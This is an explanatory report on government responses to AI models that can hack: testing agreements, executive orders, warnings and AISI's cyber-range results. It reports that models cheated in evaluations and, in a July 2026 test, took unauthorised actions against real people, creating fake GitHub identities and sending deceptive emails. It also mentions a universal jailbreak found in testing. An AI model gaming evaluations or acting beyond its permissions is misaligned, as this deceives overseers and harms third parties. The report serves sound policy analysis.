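# Government responses to AI models that can hack: what developers have been asked to do, and whether their voluntary commitments bind

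## Hacking by AI models and the ways a government can respond

Some general-purpose AI models can now find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Governments began to respond in earnest after April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's models have since overtaken it in official British tests. Government responses range from public advice to statutes, and include asking to test models before release, limiting who may use them, and seeking reports when a developer's own model breaks into somebody's systems. Much of this still depends on developers' voluntary promises, and it is often hard to tell from an announcement what a promise obliges a company to do, or whether breaking it has any consequences.

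### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a company sells a program that clinics use to send each other X-ray images. When an image arrives, the program sets aside as much memory as the sender says the file needs, without checking the file's actual size. A sender who understates the size can make the program write the extra data over neighbouring memory, including the part that determines what the program does next. Outsiders who were only meant to send images can then run commands on the clinic's server.

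That mistake is a vulnerability, which *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy was ever stated. The handbook comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the vulnerability. In this example, it is an image file with a false size and the attacker's commands in the surplus data.

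If a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw, she reports it to the company. An engineer there confirms that it is real and ranks it against other reported flaws. Programmers then write and test a patch, which is a corrected version of the faulty code. The company and the researcher publish the flaw and the patch together, and each clinic remains exposed until it installs the patch. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until the patch is ready, because disclosing it earlier can help attackers. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as more parties learn of the flaw and the wait grows longer, and that someone else could find the same flaw.

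If a criminal finds a flaw before the software's maker does, it is called a zero-day, because no patch exists and defenders have had zero days to prepare. *Timely Patching Reduces System Compromises*, from the American non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), explains that the finder tends to build an exploit or sell one on online markets where attackers bid for new zero-days. This continues until the maker learns of the flaw and rushes out a patch. Sources define the term differently, so two counts of zero-days may include different kinds of flaw. *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, requires only that the vulnerability be "previously unknown" and does not specify to whom. One of the competing definitions in CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* covers any flaw that becomes public before a fix is available, even if the maker already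 knew about it.

A flaw can remain dangerous after a patch is released. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue that flaws already made public ("N-days") are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because an attacker can find the bug by comparing the program before and after the patch. In the invented case, the new version has one extra line, which checks the size of the incoming file. A skilled attacker who reads that line knows what to try on every clinic that has not yet updated. This comparison used to be slow work for specialists, which gave clinics time to update.

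Attackers were already getting faster before the models of 2026. Google's threat researchers measured an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates the 2025 average at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. The average covers only flaws that were exploited, and many never are. Exploits were the initial means of entry in 32 per cent of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data. Yet Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the great majority to ordinary human and systemic failures.

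### Which steps a model speeds up

A model can read the image program's code and notice the missing check, but automated tools have been finding bugs for decades. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* points out that the difficulty of turning a bug into a working exploit has always slowed attackers. Newer models differ most from older ones at this step. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into "exploit primitives" (small footholds, such as the ability to overwrite a chosen piece of memory) and then combine these into a complete attack.

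Models also make reading patches faster. In the Anthropic study of N-days, Mythos Preview produced 16 working exploits for Firefox and Windows within hours, SecurityWeek reported, and the company's publicly available models also produced some when the researchers turned off their safeguards. An exploit is only part of an attack, as the study acknowledges. The intruder must still find out which clinics run the old version, and then get from the image server to something worth stealing. Models have also become better at moving through networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated, well-secured company network in a British government test. An official cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

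Defenders can use a model to find a flaw and help write the patch. But a clinic, for example, still has to learn of the update, test it and take a server offline for a while to install it, and a better model helps much less with those steps. Official British advice is now to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* (2026) identifies organisations that update infrequently or irregularly as being at significant risk. These models will therefore probably lead to more attacks of a familiar kind, sooner after each vulnerability is disclosed. The incident record so far is consistent with this. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), summarising the UK cyber agency's annual review for 2026, reports that most successful attacks among 337 incidents used familiar weaknesses, and that none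 of the AI use that the agency observed enabled a new class of attack.

### Attack, defence and who gets the model first

Attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way. A model that spots the missing size check for a criminal will also spot it for the company's own engineers, who may want a working exploit to prove that the flaw is real and urgent. The skill also looks hard to leave out of a model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one that happens to be "strikingly capable" at computer security.

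Much then depends on who gets such a model first. If the maker of the image program gets it three months before criminals do, its engineers can find and repair the flaw before anyone else looks for it. If criminals get it three months earlier, they can spend that time attacking a company that does not know about the flaw. Even if both get the model on the same day, the criminals probably have the advantage, because they need only one flaw and one clinic that is late with its updates, while the maker has to find every flaw and the clinics have to install every patch.

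Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to everyone. Cheng and colleagues cite the model's skill at exploits as a primary reason for the restriction. By May 2026 software makers were using restricted tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI to fix their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

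The drawback of giving software makers a head start is that each patch they publish reveals a flaw that was secret, and attackers can then try to exploit it before clinics install the patch. According to techUK's report of the British agency's assessment, well-resourced organisations stand to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. Using a model well also takes experienced staff, and NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber agency, recommends that they guide and validate what a model finds in an organisation's code. The head start ends as soon as attackers can obtain a comparable model elsewhere.

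### How a developer controls a model

A developer can influence what a model answers and who can use it. The measures that stop harmful answers are called safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request to get past these safeguards. A user may, for example, pretend to be testing his own server. Hacking requests are unusually hard to screen because many people who ask for help with an attack really are testing their own server, so a safeguard strict enough to stop attackers also turns defenders away.

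Some developers screen users as well as requests. Under this approach, called trusted access, only vetted users, such as a power company's security team, get the model or a less restricted version of it. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules for which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model itself. In a closed release, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account, quickly tighten a classifier or withdraw the model altogether. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model on their own hardware without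 the developer's classifiers or account checks, and further training can remove its refusals.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. The developer can delete the file from its own site and a government can forbid further distribution, but neither can reach the copies already on other machines. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same result. Government measures taken after release, such as an order to restrict customers, can therefore work on a closed model but come too late for an open one. The US government's testing body has published an assessment of one open model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

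Safeguards also affect how to interpret test results. Evaluators often switch them off, as the British testers did with the two OpenAI models, to find out what a model can do without them. A government can use the results to judge what someone who stole the weights or had a perfect jailbreak might be able to do with the model, which should be more than an ordinary customer could do.

### The government bodies involved

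The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department later renamed it CAISI and gave it new priorities, SSTI reported. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a presidential order that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". After that order, the unit's name changed to CAISSI in autumn 2026, though the older abbreviation is still more familiar. In October the administration was planning to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, according to a report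 by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals-intelligence service. Under Executive Order 14409, its director determines which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure.

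In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on how to defend themselves. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Five degrees of compulsion

A government that wants something from a developer, or from anyone else, can press for it with different degrees of force.

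- A request leaves the answer to whoever receives it. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) urged organisations to get ready for a rush of software updates, and an organisation that ignored the advice broke no rule by doing so.
- With a public pledge, a company commits itself in front of an audience. In the White House accord of September 2026, technology executives promised to try to stop their models from breaking into computer systems or entering them "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).
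- A signed agreement records what two parties will do for each other, though the developer was free not to sign. CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports.
- An executive directive is an order from a president or minister under powers that existing law already gives. It binds officials, and it binds companies only where some statute lets the executive command them. The order on "Super Intelligence" obliged federal agencies to change their vocabulary; Elon Musk, who adopted the term in the president's presence, did so of his own accord.
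- A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and it can attach penalties to a refusal. Under the EU's AI Act the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models that fails in its duties.

An instrument's practical force depends on more than whether it is labelled binding or voluntary. A statute with a high threshold may cover no existing model, and a company may follow a voluntary pledge closely because its customers care about it.

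### Five questions for every instrument

Such differences are clear from the answers to five questions: whom does the instrument cover, what must they do, by when, who checks, and what happens if they refuse? The White House accord illustrates how these questions apply.

Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists Musk, the heads of Meta, Nvidia, Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI's president among the signatories to the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch that day but is not on the list. Developers outside the United States are not part of the accord. The companies are to keep internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure the shortcomings are fixed.

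Deadlines matter because, without a date by which a board committee must exist, a company that has none can say it is still working on it, and nobody can show that it has broken its promise. The accord provides for outside auditors, but the company commissions them and their reports go to a committee of its own board. The government reads the reports only after the committee does, if it reads them at all.

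The accord is weakest in dealing with signatories that refuse to comply. Indian Defense News describes it as voluntary and "morally binding". A signatory that never hired an auditor would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but would face no penalty under the accord itself.

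## What governments have warned of, and on what evidence

A public warning is only a request, so its effect depends on whom it addresses and how good its evidence is. Much of the evidence for the British warnings since April 2026 comes from a single body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

### The first reaction to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Eight days later Liz Kendall, a British cabinet minister, published an open letter to business leaders. She wrote that serious cyberattacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, but that models could now do work that used to take rare expertise. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, she said AISI had found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. She expected more companies to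 follow Anthropic.

Kendall addressed companies of every size, because attackers go where defences are weakest. She wanted boards to discuss cyber risk regularly instead of leaving it to their IT teams. She also wanted them to rehearse their response to an attack and consider insurance, and she recommended Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar appeal in a letter to the Financial Times. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* points out that the government was recommending the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones.

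In May 2025 the NCSC predicted, in *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, that by 2027 AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. It also expected developers to put speed ahead of security when building new models. The forecast was mostly about AI making parts of an intrusion more efficient, but by April 2026 AISI was describing a model that could carry out a whole simulated attack by itself.

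### The Last Ones

Testers have often used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, and a real intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence across many machines.

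AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, to measure that. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and results were still improving at that limit. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes equipment that runs industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack the industrial ones.

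In May AISI tested a later version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower is further evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that range before.

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. The test range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would get through a well-defended network.

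Kendall also claimed in the letter that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from eight. AISI measures something narrower, the length of the self-contained hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI determines partly by timing experts and partly by estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time at 8 months, as estimated in November 2025, and at 4.7 months, as estimated in February 2026. At the first rate, task length grows nearly threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold.

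Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is hard to tell by how much because they solved nearly everything in the set, which has only six tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than twelve. The rapid growth seems well supported. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out, and results from METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months for software tasks. However, the harm that attackers can do doesn't necessarily double when the length of tasks does.

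### From advice to firms to demands on developers

On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they told leaders to expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. The NSA also published the statement on its own site.

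*Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the five steps the agencies gave organisations: cut unnecessary access and connections, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for a breach on the assumption that one will happen. None is for AI developers, though the agencies also called for technology that is secure by design, which is partly up to whoever builds it. Muncaster notes that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury had already raised an alarm over frontier AI.

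Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) described the alliance's joint statement as light on detail and mostly a repetition of core advice. The American agency CISA was more specific with the federal government, cutting its deadline for fixing serious flaws to three days. The joint statement set no such deadline for private hospitals or power companies.

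In August, the NCSC turned its attention to model developers after their own agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said in the NCSC statement that developers and users needed strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected from the outset, and that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told developers in a speech in London on 12 October to listen when their scientists warned of serious dangers and to investigate unexpected behaviour. According to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), he added, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The same day, AISI published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need.

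ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Narayan also warned the public that Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" to suffer a major attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare. His speech came with measures that the government was still considering. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that it contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even incident reporting might become a duty only for the operators of essential services that AI agents attack.

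In November the NCSC again addressed likely victims. Launching its annual review, Horne warned of a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and called on their leaders to take responsibility, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI had reached a "tipping point". He hoped for a global agreement and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

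### Zero Energy

AISI published its strongest evidence the next day. It had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the security design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a route through it for a model to find.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network with three separately administered parts: corporate, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI gave the model no guidance beyond its goal, which was to recover the password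 hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research part's main administrator.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is a poor explanation for these results, because a model that could solve the range three times in four would have only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

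GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

The models' methods seem to have surprised AISI as much as the score did. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

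Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to take systems off the internet unless those systems need to be there, and to replace or disconnect any exposed system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Haigh acknowledged that the advice was old but said it had become more urgent, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

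### What the tests leave out

The test's most important omission is probably a security team. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for an intruder and responding. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert team a fair chance to notice something. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Haigh said that attacks of this kind would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. He also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

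AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, the models started partly inside the network, though without passwords. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

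Other differences made the network easier to attack. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, which most organisations now depend on to manage logins. It's unclear whether that last difference helps attackers or defenders. Real networks have more protections from outside suppliers, but also more old machines and careless employees.

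Other limits mean the results may understate what the models can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. Separately, AISI reported in July that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, so it is risky to rely on any cyber score without checking how the model achieved it.

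AISI had disabled the model's safeguards. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model has stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber requests and extra vetting for wider access. These differences are a good reason not to assume that an ordinary customer could repeat the attack.

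How much reassurance it offers depends on how well the safeguards hold. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that worked across harmful cyber requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The episode shows why a developer's assurance is weaker evidence than an independent test, though it doesn't show that the Astra safeguards are weak, because it concerned an older model.

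Safeguards matter less once a comparable open-weight model exists. Haigh put the lag between the best models and open ones at four to six months, and expected open models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so with that lag an open equivalent would appear between March and May, though this date is quite uncertain. AISI measured a similar lag in July, but cautioned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would reproduce the most recent jumps.

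### Whether the warnings are overstated

The sceptics first accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* sets out their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its release did not lead to a catastrophe.

AISI's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. But it is not reassuring that a second company reached the same level within weeks, as Kendall had told businesses to expect. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about what GPT-5.5 could do, because OpenAI released it with safeguards and limited the riskier uses to vetted customers. Criminals may also need time to learn how to use a new tool.

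The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, raised a milder objection. In testimony titled *The AI Security Landscape*, its witness argued that the cyber skills of current models follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump, but agreed that they pose credible risks to critical infrastructure. AISI's May figures don't settle whether there was a jump, because AISI could not tell whether the two newest models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The answer may not matter much to a company deciding how quickly to patch, since skills that double every few months can stay on trend and still overtake defences designed for last year's attackers.

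A third doubt is whether success in a simulation carries over to real software. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, has some evidence that it does. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. (Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide.) The improvement therefore isn't confined to AISI's ranges, though neither model solved any challenges at the top level, which Irregular calls Elite.

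Actual attacks are harder to interpret. AFP reported in December that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British attack left many online benefit services unavailable for days, and the British government had not said who was responsible. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better-written phishing email to a break-in that a model carried out alone. The NCSC found that AI had not enabled any new class of attack in the incidents it observed, and that finding is still the better guide to the year as a whole.

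The sceptics had a reasonable case in April, when the evidence was a few successes against an undefended network. Their case is much weaker after Zero Energy. Haigh's strongest reply to them is that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so ordinary companies may be at risk even if the test proves nothing about the best-defended ones. It is still unclear how often defenders would catch such an attack, and AISI has not tested that in its published ranges.

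### Who has to act

Of nine public warnings between April and December 2026, only Whitehouse's statement in August and Narayan's speech in October asked anything of AI developers. Six asked potential victims to defend themselves better: Kendall's letter, Horne's letter, the NCSC's notice about a wave of patches, the Five Eyes statement, the launch of the annual review and Haigh's advice in December. The remaining warning, Burnham's appeal, was mainly to other governments.

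Neither demand on developers came with a deadline, an inspector or a penalty. Narayan told companies not to release anything they could not control, but left that judgement to them.

The imbalance exists at least partly because the NCSC's job is to advise organisations on defence, and patching helps against any attacker, whichever model they use. Britain also has limited power over companies based elsewhere, and Narayan acknowledged in his speech that other countries develop much of the technology Britain depends on.

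All nine warnings are British or joint Five Eyes publications. European, Asian and financial authorities may have asked more of developers, so the two-in-nine figure should be tested against a wider set. Governments can also make demands of developers in private or through signed testing agreements, which a count of public warnings leaves out.

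## Voluntary testing by governments before release

No American or British statute requires developers to submit new models for testing before release, so either government needs a developer's consent to examine one early. Several companies have consented by signing agreements with a testing institute. Since June 2026, the United States has had a second route under Executive Order 14409, in which the NSA has the most authority.

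### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding gives the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes such memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute probably couldn't sue a company that broke its agreement by withholding a model.

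Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often hand over models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

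Neither announcement guarantees testers a minimum number of days. That could matter a lot because thorough tests are slow. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took over 42 hours. A tester who received such a model two days before release would have little time to repeat a run or investigate a strange result.

The announcements don't give CAISI the power to delay a release, either. NIST describes the aims as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a jailbreak defeated a model's safeguards, the developer would decide whether to fix the problem before releasing the model.

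CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). About a week after the executive order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that they also told CAISI to take down the announcement of its three new agreements. CAISI kept testing internally. The halt may have had exceptions, since CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from that June. But in November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

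Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, in a letter that Sen. Budd's office (2026) released on 30 June. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits the unit with showing the public how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. Confidentiality owed to developers can't explain a halt to that work, since anyone can download an open model and test it.

### AISI's access in Britain

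AISI also depends on developers' consent, but its access can be deep. For the Zero Energy tests, it had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and disabled the safeguards. AISI still publishes results, but it published these about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The tests could therefore inform OpenAI and the British government before the release, but not companies that wanted to prepare their networks. Needing consent also limits what AISI can check. For example, it could not verify OpenAI's final fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

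Testing a model without its safeguards can cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber evaluations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key classifiers. It attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents, and began building new network controls and real-time monitoring. A government that asks for a model without safeguards must be able to contain it, which may be difficult for an institute with little money.

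### What section 3 of the order provides

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in May some American officials wanted the government to get first access to new models without being able to block their release. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, comes close to that. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

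The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for counting a model as a covered frontier model. The order does not define those capabilities. It also leaves out other dangers, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

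The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, among others. The order is slightly ambiguous about what the director determines, because the preceding sentence concerns where the threshold lies, not whether a particular model passes it. Two law firms, Cooley in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* and Wilson Sonsini in a separate commentary, interpret the order to mean that the director also decides about individual models. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not name it among those the director must consult on a determination.

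A developer starts the process by asking whether a model under development is covered. The order sets no deadline for the answer, and officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer will find it hard to challenge a decision based on classified tests and an undisclosed standard.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90. A developer that offered only five days would still comply with the order. The access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. However, under a general clause at the end, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose model leaked from a government computer could not sue under the order itself and would have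 to rely on a separate agreement or some other law.

The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Much of the press counted them back from public release instead, including an AFP report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, and Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners and so had no public release date to count back from.

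Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the stated aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so such organisations may be candidates for partnership. The order has no provision for disagreements between developers and the government over a partner.

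Finally, a clause bars reading section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the clause does not limit the government's powers under other statutes. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, which the government had already used that June to take two Anthropic models off the market. It also notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to demand information from developers.

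### A calendar for one model

Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 12 April. If it uses the whole 30 days, the calendar might look like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether the model is covered |
| 22 January | The director of the NSA determines that it is |
| 30 January | Government testers get access |
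| February | The developer and the government choose trusted partners |
| 1 March | The partners receive the model |
| 12 April | The developer releases the model to the public |

The government gets the model 72 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, its testers would get the model on 13 March, 12 days after the partners.

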